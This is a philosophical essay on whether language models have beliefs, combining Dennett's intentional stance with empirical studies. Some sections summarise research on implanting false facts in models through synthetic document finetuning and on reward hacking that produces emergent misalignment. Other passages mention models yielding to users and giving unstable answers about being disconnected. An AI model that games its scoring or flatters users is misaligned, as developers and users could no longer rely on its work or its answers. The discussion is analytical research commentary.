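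The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. But the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36. Knowing a belief's stability therefore seems to help a little in predicting how it will respond to pressure. High stability can also be bad, since a model may hold on to a false belief despite good evidence.

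*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea without looking inside the network. It began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 tries. Misleading material in the context reduced the model's accuracy on these questions from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had correctly named the Brazilian mathematician who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer after other agents agreed on a different one.

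Xu and colleagues' measure combines how often a model answers the main question correctly with how often it answers related questions correctly. A model that always gets the main question right, and gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Among facts the model had answered perfectly, they compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. In one test with misleading peers, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the high-scoring facts and 28.8 points on the low-scoring facts. For a reasoning version of the model, the falls were 11.3 and 22.6 points. Asking about related facts therefore helps a predictor find fragile beliefs that repeating the original question would miss.

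### Beliefs that researchers put there

A predictor normally has to find out what a model believes before predicting how it will behave. Researchers can skip this step by implanting a false fact and checking whether the model behaves as a believer would. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) did this with false claims, including one that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F.

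They tested whether an implanted fact affected related tasks, whether it survived challenges, and whether the network represented it like other claims it treated as true. For the cake claim, they had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. The maintenance task never mentions the claim, but the claim could affect the estimate because hotter ovens may wear out sooner.

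Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting facts in Llama 3.3 70B. A persuasive system prompt made the model use the false fact in related tasks, but the model often abandoned it under scrutiny. Directly editing the weights that store a fact mostly failed even on related tasks. Synthetic document finetuning worked best. It trains the model on thousands of invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the claim as true. The model held on to most facts implanted this way when warned that the training had been false, and also through four turns of debate with another model. In a separate test on a Qwen model, longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

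The fine-tuned models were least reliable when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. One learned an inverse cube law of gravity, under which doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. It used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Attributing a belief in this law to the model predicts the first behavior but not the second. The two tasks seem to require separate attributions, even though the weights are the same.

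Inside the model, ordinary truth probes tended to classify the implanted false claims as true, but probes designed to find any difference between these claims and real knowledge could distinguish most of them, missing only the most plausible ones. A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claims, because the probes may pick up traces of the invented documents' style.

#### Believing whatever the prompt states

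Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

On simple questions about new facts, this rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model followed a fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from, so its low rate doesn't mean it ignored the prompt. The trained model was still worse at defending the facts than models trained on each fact separately.

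Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the facts without mentioning the prompt. Its scores improved, and a tool for reading its internal activity showed few signs that it considered the facts false. But they warn that training a model to pass a test of belief makes the test harder to trust. The scores could have risen because the model believed the facts more deeply, or only because it had learned not to mention the prompt.

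#### A belief that failed to guide learning

Passing these tests also doesn't guarantee that an implanted belief will affect later training as expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Like training on insecure code, learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, unless the model is told in a prompt during training that the hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny tried to implant the belief that it is acceptable before this training began.

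Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described hacking favorably, defended this view when challenged, and judged its own hacks more leniently. They next trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose faulty tests rewarded hacking. If the model had fully accepted that hacking was compatible with good behavior, we might expect it to hack without becoming malicious.

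The model trained on the documents instead became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on them. Its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Stating the same idea in a prompt during training did prevent the wider misalignment. In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to new ethical positions did affect what the model learned, so implanted ideas can sometimes guide later training. Jose and Stastny suggest training on documents is better at creating associations than at overriding existing ones, such as the one between hacking and bad character.

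A belief that predicts a model's answers well may still be a poor guide to how training will change its character, which limits what we can infer from behavioral tests. A failed prediction of this kind doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief, because belief-desire prediction covers what an agent will do, not how an algorithm will change the agent's weights.

### What happens in longer tasks?

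A kidney-screening prompt ends with one decision, but a software agent may take hundreds of steps, each adding text that can affect the next. If an attributed belief predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of predicting 20 steps in a row is only 36%. Smolin and Wilder test only events that either happen or don't, and they leave tasks beyond single decisions for future work.

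Evidence from longer tasks suggests that models' errors become less consistent as their reasoning or actions get longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated errors into bias, which pushes a model's answers in the same wrong direction, and variance, which makes its answers differ from one try to the next:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

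Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 1. The second model is more accurate, but its errors are harder to predict.

Hägele and colleagues gave science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety to models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually with at least 30 tries each. Variance made up more of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every try, so inferring a stable desire for survival from one reply would have given little basis for predicting the next.

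Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check this, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument may be able to support more of a question's possible answers than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than from models tending to lose track of their goals.

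Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their error-incoherence stayed the same or rose slightly. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this measure is weak evidence of whether a model pursues a coherent goal. A very capable model could count as incoherent because its tiny errors are almost all variance, yet still pursue a harmful goal effectively, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply to the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

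The study didn't measure whether errors within a single run are consistent with one another. Two runs might go wrong in different ways because the model adopts a different mistaken view in each, then acts sensibly on it. In Slocum and colleagues' reasoning tests, a model that had settled on a true or false belief early in its reasoning rarely reversed it later. In the branching test, answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another best. Both results concern short tasks, but they suggest that someone predicting an agent's next step should read what it has already written in that run, and not rely only on how the model behaved in other runs.

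## How irrational can a believer be?

People contradict themselves, choose differently when the wording changes and forget to use what they know, yet we still predict their behavior from their beliefs and desires. If having beliefs required perfect rationality, nobody would have any. A language model's irrationality therefore counts against its having beliefs only if it is more irrational than a believer can be, and philosophers disagree about where that limit is.

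### Stich's objection

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich argues that Dennett's account can't describe ordinary mistakes. Suppose an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends the craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he slipped while working out the setting by hand, or perhaps he saw an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. In both explanations, he fails to draw the right conclusion from his beliefs. Dennett's ideal system draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, so neither explanation could be true of it. Desires raise the same problem, since a man who knows that chocolate gives him a week of painful hives may buy a bar anyway.

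Dennett claims that we doubt someone's rationality only as a last resort. Stich disagrees, and gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands back two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, rather than that he is cheating or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

The "hard line", one of two possible defenses Stich finds in Dennett's work, keeps the ideal of rationality and holds that people come close enough to it, perhaps because evolution favors animals with true beliefs. Stich answers that evolution favors useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that once got sick from a food may do well to treat all similar food as poisonous if it has plenty else to eat. This defense is even weaker for language models, because pretraining rewards predicting what people write, whether or not it is true.

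The "soft line" describes people as imperfect versions of the ideal, with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Stich thinks this is clearly better, but Dennett had doubts. He compared a theory of belief that allows a certain amount of error to a chess rule that allows a few illegal moves in a game.

### Dennett's reply

Dennett (1981) replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* with a fuller version of the lemonade stand. A glass costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy gives back a dime and a penny. If the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, apologize and hand over two more cents, because we assume he wants to be honest and believes he gave the right change. So even when someone has just made a mistake, we predict what he does next by assuming he is mostly rational.

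It is much harder to say what he believed when he handed over the coins. He might have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or that lemonade costs 14 cents. If we asked him about any of these directly, he would probably give the right answer. Dennett concludes that there may be no fact about which false belief he had. To explain the slip, we have to look at how he does sums, which means taking the design stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett adds that two different sets of beliefs may fit someone's behavior about equally well, and better than any others, but that whether they do is an objective fact, so belief isn't a matter of taste.

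The reply works well for an isolated slip, because the surrounding predictions still come true. But some models don't recover as the boy would. After a bare objection in Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B dropped most of its right answers and corrected few of its wrong ones. We would expect a boy who had given the right change to recount it and stand by it. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model answering a trivia question may have nothing to check.

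Dennett's reply also leaves out predictable mistakes. He accepted that a chess player might predict that an opponent will forget about a knight once the queen moves. But he considered this a loose generalization about human weakness, which would become a prediction from the design or physical stance if someone supported it rigorously. "This model will drop its answer if you object" is the same kind of prediction. Although it mentions an answer and an objection, it comes from watching how the model behaves, not from working out what a rational agent would do.

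### How much rationality is enough?

Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker requirement in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). A believer has to make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants, and it has to remove some of the contradictions in its beliefs. Cherniak argued that nothing with limited time and memory could meet the full ideal. Checking whether n unrelated statements are consistent with a truth table requires going through 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. For 138 statements, that is about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ combinations. Even a computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need roughly 20 billion years.

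People miss easy inferences too. Cherniak describes a man who knows that a flame can ignite gasoline but holds a lit match near a gas tank to see whether it is empty.

Almost any language model that answers questions sensibly makes some of the right inferences, so most models would probably pass Cherniak's test. But to predict what a system will do, we also need to know which inferences it will make, and Cherniak thought that a theory of belief should specify which ones are easy. We know which inferences are easy for people largely from our own experience, but the order of difficulty is different for models. Chaudhry and colleagues' model, for example, could combine two facts more easily than reverse one.

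Stich drops the ideal. He thinks we attribute a belief to someone when their state of mind resembles the one that would lead us to express that belief sincerely. The resemblance depends partly on what they would infer. He illustrates this with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, allows an operation that causes an explosion, although his data logically entailed an equation that signals danger. Nobody could have known about the entailment at the time, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months later. Otto has memorized an instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. He is paying attention and sees the light flash, but he does nothing, and afterward he says that evacuating never occurred to him.

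Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed. Oscar's failure gives us no reason to doubt that he believed his data. We would suspect Otto of a hidden motive, or doubt that he had learned the instruction, because we can't imagine making his mistake ourselves. Stich concludes that irrationality is an obstacle to attributing beliefs when it is blatant and incomprehensible, but not when it is familiar.

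He also doubts that anyone has a general theory of what a system ought to believe, which Dennett's strategy requires. It is unclear whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying past or only that food is nearby, and just as unclear what a language model ought to believe when the texts it learned from disagree.

Some philosophers deny that belief requires any minimum of rationality. If they are right, no amount of inconsistency could prove that a model has no beliefs. But knowing the beliefs of a thoroughly irrational model would be little help in predicting what it does.

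### In-between believers

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions, much like a personality trait. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying them. Someone may have only part of the pattern. A man who calls plaid dungarees hideous but happily wears them every weekend is in between believing and not believing, and no hidden fact about his brain would settle whether he believes it.

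Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among these dispositions, so a model without conscious experiences could be an in-between believer at best. To avoid deciding whether models are conscious, he defines "belief*," which requires only the right behavior and inferences. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it in answering related questions, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and continues to do so unless it encounters contrary evidence.

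In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first said iron, then listed the elements in order and ended with cobalt, which is correct. He thought it was probably wrong to attribute a belief* about this to the model, though he was more willing to attribute beliefs* about facts as widely known as the capital of France. Newer models are much less likely to contradict themselves on a clear factual question. Schwitzgebel sets no exact standard for consistency. He notes that people are inconsistent too, and that an attribution only has to be good enough for its purpose.

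"In between" describes a model with one-way recall better than a plain yes or no does. But two in-between models can behave in opposite ways. One might state a fact whenever asked but never use it, while the other might use it without being able to state it. To predict what either model will do, we need to know which dispositions it has.

### Several sets of beliefs

David Lewis gave a more specific account of inconsistency in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs therefore put an angle of at least 50 degrees between the street and the railroad, which contradicts the third. Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs had split into overlapping fragments, each of them consistent:

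| Beliefs in the fragment | What follows from them |
|---|---|
| The street runs east–west and is parallel to the railroad | The railroad runs more or less east–west |
| The railroad runs north–south and is parallel to the street | The street runs more or less north–south |

Different fragments of his beliefs guided him in different situations, so he never acted on all three at once. When he put them together, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

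In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If Lewis had held all three beliefs in a single set and drawn every conclusion from them, he would have believed everything, and nobody could have predicted where he would walk. If his beliefs are instead split into two fragments, someone who knows which one is active can predict which way he will turn.

Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that fragmentation can even be useful. If people automatically accept what they seem to perceive, some of their beliefs will be wrong, and keeping beliefs in separate compartments limits the damage from any one error. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent a fragmented person with a table of the information available for each task. For example, many people struggle to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but can say at once that "dreamt" does. The information is available for the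 second task but not the first, much as a model may recall a fact in only one direction.

With enough fragments, we can also explain any set of answers. If we attribute a separate fragment to a model for each of 20 answers, the attribution fits them all but doesn't help us predict the next one, so it is no more useful than attributing beliefs to Dennett's lectern. Attributing two fragments that account for the same 20 answers is informative if we can tell beforehand which one a new question will activate.

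### How wording changes people's choices

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how strongly wording can affect people in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Each of two groups read the options in different words:

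| Group | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| 155 students | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other. David Mandel has since argued that some people understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200," in which case the two versions don't mean the same thing to them.

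Wording affects people's reasoning as well. In one task, people see four cards and are asked which ones they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, but most people leave out the odd number. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich notes that people do just as badly with envelopes, but substantially better when the rule connects two things in a more realistic way.

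### Do models fare any worse?

People have these faults too, so it may seem unfair to hold them against models. The speaker in Jessica's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) makes this point to an audience that objects to the word "beliefs." People's reported beliefs depend on how researchers ask about them, don't always explain their decisions and often break the rules of probability. One reader suggested instead that, arguably, people don't have beliefs either.

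The comparison with people defeats the argument that a system with any inconsistent answers has no beliefs, but it doesn't show that models have beliefs. An interpretationist counts people as believers because predictions about them succeed despite their mistakes. In an example of Dennett's, a woman learns on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. People can be bad at probability and still be this predictable. For models, we have to check separately whether the predictions succeed, and that depends on how common the models' errors are, where they occur and whether we would expect them.

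Some models make fewer errors than people on some tests. The models in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* answered reworded value questions more consistently than people did. Rewording the prompts in ProtectionBench changed models' overall choices by only a few points, compared with 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, although the ProtectionBench rewordings weren't designed to change the choice. But even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* were sometimes inconsistent about things that most people find easy.

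A person and a model with the same error rate can also differ in how well we can predict their answers. Suppose each gets 10 out of 100 questions wrong. All of the person's errors are on the 20 questions that involve long sums, while the model's are scattered at random. We can trust the person completely on the other 80 questions. Each of the model's answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, so its chance of answering 20 new questions of this kind without an error is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

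Human framing effects are fairly predictable. People tend to avoid risk when the options describe lives saved and to accept it when they describe deaths, so we can predict the direction of the change in a new group. Models also make some predictable errors, such as failing to reverse facts from training. But the effects of rewording are less predictable, since Sadrieh found that a phrasing that helped with one item often hurt with another. Findings about one model also may not apply to another, even one from the same company. Sonnet 5 gave way to users far more often than Opus 5 did.

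A predictor who reasons from human experience has the most trouble with the least familiar errors. Some of Lin and colleagues' models could produce a celebrity's name unaided but couldn't pick it out of a list. We can imagine giving the wrong change, but it is hard to imagine making this mistake. On Stich's account, such a model is closer to Otto than to Oscar, and we should hesitate to say that it believes what we would believe if we gave the same answer.

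Familiarity depends on the observer, however. An error that baffles a new user may be routine to someone who has worked with the model for a month. Dennett denied that a machine could be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from another's. If he is right, an unfamiliar error shows that our reasoning is a poor guide to the model's, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has no belief.

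## Do the failures defeat the intentional stance or limit it to contexts?

Suppose a town planner asks a chatbot whether the town should charge for parking, and it says yes. In a separate conversation, a shopkeeper asks the same question, and it says no. Anyone who took the first answer as the model's opinion would have mispredicted the second. There are at least four ways to respond to such a failure:

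| Response | Reading of the two answers | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat | The model has no opinion about parking, and the two prompts triggered different replies | Nothing that depends on its having an opinion |
| Local | Each conversation has its own believer | The planner's chatbot keeps supporting charges, and the shopkeeper's keeps opposing them |
| Hidden stability | The model has one constant aim, such as pleasing the user | Another shopkeeper also gets a "no" |
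| Mixed | The best description depends on what we want to predict | Each conversation continues in line with the opinion in it, while the model's training explains why the opinions differ |

### Too many aims

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. An agent with a goal pursues it by different means as circumstances change, as when someone who wants to catch a flight takes a taxi because the train isn't running. But if a slight rewording of the prompt makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to one end. They credit this worry to Shanahan and colleagues' work on role play. Shanahan (2025) describes chatbots as able to adopt "an endless variety of personas" when suitably prompted.

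Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that posttraining leaves models with shallow dispositions, so that when two of them conflict, the wording of the prompt determines which one prevails. He is writing about safety and deliberately takes no position on whether models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein apply his argument to desires. Pretraining, posttraining, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape what an AI agent does, with no clear order of priority. If an agent's apparent goals are only a patchwork of these influences, it may not have coherent desires. They add that agents get their objectives from users and typically start each session with no memory of the last.

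These last two points seem weaker. Employees get objectives from their managers, and someone with amnesia can still have beliefs for an afternoon. Agents also have abilities that the argument implies they lack. As Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, a coding agent can divide a large task into parts, test its work and change its plan when something fails. If it can't install a library, it may write the missing function itself, much as a person might take a taxi when there is no train.

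The argument from instability is therefore strongest against the idea that a model has the same aims in every session. It doesn't show that an agent has no aims during one session, or explain why attributed beliefs predicted the strongest models' decisions so well in Smolin and Wilder's tests, even in new domains. Shanahan himself notes that some weaknesses of early models, such as patchy reasoning, are becoming less pronounced.

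#### An objection that doesn't depend on failure

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita accepts that the intentional stance can predict a system's behavior very accurately. He objects that words like "believe" and "want" imply that a model has the same kind of psychology as a living thing. We could explain a robot vacuum's route by saying it wants to check the apartment for dust, but this wouldn't describe what happens inside the machine. People evolved to read one another's minds, and he thinks a chatbot's fluent sentences trigger this ability by mistake.

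He proposes describing models with "cognitive graphs," which show how a system gets from a query, through its stored information, to an output. In the graph that replaces belief, the output has a certainty between 0 and 1. For example, a model asked the color of the sky might answer "blue" with a certainty of 0.9.

DeVita's argument doesn't rely on mispredictions, so the failures in the earlier sections don't support it and more accurate predictions wouldn't rebut it. It counts against interpretationism, which treats successful prediction as enough for belief, but not against using the stance as a method. How much his replacement changes is also unclear. To predict whether the model will bet on a blue sky, we would have to say how a certainty of 0.9 affects its choices, and the certainty would then function as a belief.

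His warning is still useful to anyone predicting a model's behavior. Someone who says that a model "wants" to help may also expect what accompanies wanting in people, such as impatience with a user who keeps changing the request, but those predictions need separate evidence.

### A believer for each conversation

In one reply, Goldstein and Levinstein accept the instability and say that each session produces a different agent. If you ask a model for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, the chess-playing agent wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. Both tasks are difficult, and attributing a goal to each agent helps explain how it manages its task.

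What happens earlier in a conversation can also affect a model's later choices, much as experience affects a person's. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Mei and colleagues that used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the receiver rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously been the receiver. A later version's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as the receiver if it had previously been the proposer. These results don't show that beliefs explain the effect.

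The local view also helps explain how a model with fixed weights could have beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that to believe something, one must be able to change that belief in response to strong evidence against it. A trained model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so the model as a whole seems to fail this requirement. But an instance can revise its answer when new information enters its context. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that Helton's argument leaves room for beliefs that exist only while the model is processing a particular context.

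Chalmers also ties the believer to a conversation. He describes the believer as a virtual entity, since different computers may handle successive messages in one chat. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world, though the shopper deals with a single cart that reliably keeps its contents. Likewise, the shopkeeper talks to one chatbot throughout her conversation, whichever machines are running the model.

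#### What quasi-beliefs add

Chalmers claims only that this entity has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if interpreting it as having the belief makes sense of its behavior and helps predict it. This leaves open whether the system also has the real belief. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers will eventually have to settle that question. DeVita finds quasi-beliefs hollow, and thinks that someone who looks only for them could miss whatever distinctive states a model does have.

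Calling a model's beliefs "quasi-beliefs" makes no difference to prediction. A model has a quasi-belief only if attributing the belief to it predicts its behavior, so a model whose answers followed no pattern wouldn't have quasi-beliefs either. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, though not on every subject.

Another worry is that systems qualify for quasi-beliefs too easily. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, looked for keywords in what the user typed and used them to fill in stock replies. Someone could interpret it as wanting to hear about the user's family, but a list of its rules predicts its replies much better, so there is little reason to attribute that desire. Nobody has a list of rules for a large language model that is short enough to use instead.

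A strictly local view would ignore what instances have in common, even though this helped with prediction in the branching test. A better version attributes some beliefs to the model in every context and adds separate ones only where contexts differ.

### One hidden aim

Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that the model may be stable. A politician who promises drivers one thing and cyclists another may have a stable desire for votes. A model that wanted above all to please the user might similarly give the planner and the shopkeeper different answers. The conflict would then be evidence that the model says things it doesn't believe, not that it has no beliefs.

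This would suit the intentional stance well, because one desire would explain many different answers. It also makes the testable prediction that the model should start to favor parking charges if the shopkeeper complains that commuters leave their cars outside her shop all day.

But wanting to please the user can't explain differences that have nothing to do with the user. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes made conflicting choices when given exactly the same ProtectionBench prompt. Wanting to please the user also doesn't explain the reversal curse, since a user who asks who directed a film would be pleased to hear the name. And a user's false claims shifted frontier models' answers about as much whether or not the models had read that the user would never see the reply.

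A defender could say that the model's real aim is to please the people who trained it, or to give whatever answers training rewarded. Each such revision makes the aim fit more of the model's behavior but rule out less. A broad aim such as Frankish's chat game, in which the model wants only to give cooperative replies, fits most conversations without these revisions. But to predict which cooperative reply the model will give, we also need to know what it believes in that conversation, so we may have to combine a constant desire with beliefs specific to each conversation.

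### Does a new believer excuse every failure?

The local view has a more serious problem. If the shopkeeper's chatbot supports free parking in its third message and opposes it in its fifth, a defender could say that a new believer took over in between. As with adding fragments of belief, if defenders did this after every failed prediction, no failure would ever count against the intentional stance.

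Dennett (1991) gives a test that can answer this objection in *Real Patterns*. He printed six frames of 900 dots, using a program that repeated ten black dots and ten white dots to make stripes. He added varying amounts of random noise, and in one frame the noise hid the stripes completely.

The most direct way to send someone a frame is to list all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits. If the stripes are fairly clear, describing them and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list. With enough noise, there are so many exceptions that describing the stripes and listing the exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot.

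We can apply the same test to beliefs. Suppose we ask a model 20 yes-or-no questions in each of 10 contexts, which gives us 200 answers, and then try three ways of attributing beliefs to it:

| Attribution | What we have to write down | Answers it gets right | Forecast for an eleventh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of beliefs | 20 entries | 140 of 200 | The same 20 answers again |
| Ten sets, one per context | 200 entries | 200 of 200 | None |
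| Two characters | 40 entries and 10 labels | 185 of 200 | Most of the answers, once we have seen a few |

Each context is labeled with the character who is answering. Suppose that each character appears in five contexts and that they agree on nine of the questions. On the other 11, a single set of beliefs can be right only about half the time, which is why it gets just 140 answers right. That is only about 15 more than the roughly 125 that the best-fitting single set would get right if the model had tossed a coin for every answer.

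To compare the attributions by Dennett's test, we have to include the bits needed to record their exceptions. Each entry or label takes one bit. The attribution of one set of beliefs takes 20 bits, and identifying its 60 wrong answers among 200 takes about 180 more. The total is about 200 bits, which is no fewer than listing the answers would take. The attribution of two characters takes 50 bits, but identifying its 15 wrong answers takes only about 81 more, for a total of about 131. This saving shows that the characters are a real pattern.

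The ten separate sets don't shorten the description, because they just repeat the answers. Dennett considers a similar trick, in which someone names the frames A to F and transmits only the letter "F." But a system that could name every possible frame would need names as long as the frames themselves. In our example, 20 questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, so picking out one set takes 20 bits, the same as writing down the answers. "The believer in context seven" is a short name for a set of answers only because we have already listed those answers.

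#### The eleventh context

The two characters also help us predict new answers. Suppose that each is equally likely to appear in the eleventh context, and that the model again gives the answer on that character's list 92.5% of the time. If we ask three of the 11 questions on which the characters differ and choose the character that fits at least two of the answers, we will choose correctly about 98% of the time. We can then expect to predict between 15 and 16 of the remaining 17 answers correctly, compared with about 12 using the single set of beliefs.

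We can't use the ten separate sets to predict behavior in the new context, because none of them belongs to it. We could assume that the new context will resemble one of the old ones, but we would need a rule for telling which one. Adding that rule would begin to group the contexts, as the attribution with two characters already does.

An attribution like this can fail because we stated in advance how many errors to expect, about one in 13 answers. If half the forecasts turn out to be wrong, we can't dismiss the errors as noise. Dennett describes two people who bet on the next item in a noisy series. Each relies on a different pattern and allows for a certain number of errors, and if both patterns are real, both get rich. He contrasts them with astrologers, who have made money by selling their patterns but never by betting on them.

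In another of Dennett's examples, someone defending a failed prediction insists that a woman thought the bullets in a gun were chocolates wrapped in foil, so she didn't believe it was loaded. The defender then has to explain why she thought that, and each excuse makes the description longer. According to Geometry Matters, Millhouse argues that the more complex an interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The same argument applies to a predictor who keeps adding believers to a conversation, because each one makes the interpretation more complex.

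### Where one context ends and another begins

If we choose one of the ten labels only after reading all 20 answers, it doesn't predict any of them. The local view therefore requires that we can identify the boundary between contexts before the behavior it explains. An early answer can show which character will give the later ones, as the three test questions did, but we can't use it to explain itself.

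Several of the boundaries in earlier sections meet this condition. A request to play a demon comes before the demon's answers. We can check whether a document is in the context before asking about the facts in it. In the drift experiments, the user's latest message predicted well how far the next reply would be from the usual Assistant. Activity inside the network can also mark a boundary, since the toxic persona feature sometimes became active before a model's replies showed any misalignment. Persona vectors matter to the debate in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) over whether a mind would belong to the model, the instance or the persona, partly because they could help identify the active persona without relying on the answers we want to predict.

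Conflicting answers to an identical prompt don't meet the condition. When DeepSeek received the same ProtectionBench prompt four times, nothing in the context distinguished the attempts before DeepSeek began to write. If a model reasons before answering, its reasoning becomes part of the context, and a reader can often predict the answer from it. Before the model has written any reasoning, we can give only the probability of each answer.

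Many effects of rewording also can't be treated as differences in context. The effect of a phrasing varies from one question to the next, so we would need a separate context for each combination of phrasing and question, which amounts to listing every answer. We have to count these mispredictions as errors instead, and if there are too many, we should stop attributing a belief on that subject to the model.

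#### A changed mind or a new believer?

A clear boundary doesn't always mean that there is a new believer. Suppose a user tells a model that Saturn's largest moon is Rhea, and the model agrees. It is simpler to say that the same believer changed its mind about one moon than to introduce a new believer and write out all of its beliefs. If the model also started to describe the planets as a medieval astronomer would, and its aims changed, it would be shorter to describe a new character.

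When the character changes within a conversation, someone who follows Chalmers may see one chatbot that has changed its views, while someone who tracks personas sees two characters. In some cases, both descriptions may fit. Dennett's point that two sets of beliefs can fit one person about equally well applies here too. In *Real Patterns* he adds that the two sets may disagree about important predictions, with no deeper fact to show which is the real one. If he is right, we may not need to decide whether the believer is the conversation or the character, and can use whichever works better for the prediction at hand.

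We can also use the condition to decide which attributions to limit to a context. In the invented example, both characters gave the same answers to nine questions, so we can treat those answers as the model's beliefs in every context. Only the other 11 need separate attributions for each character. In practice, the shared answers will mostly be about well-known facts, while opinions, aims and claims about the model itself are more likely to vary.

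### When training predicts the mistake

The mixed view is that we should change stance as the task requires. Dennett says predictions are most reliable from the physical stance, less reliable from the design stance, and least reliable from the intentional stance. But the more reliable stances take more work and are harder to apply to new cases. For example, we can often predict what someone will do from what she believes, while tracing every signal in her brain would be hopeless.

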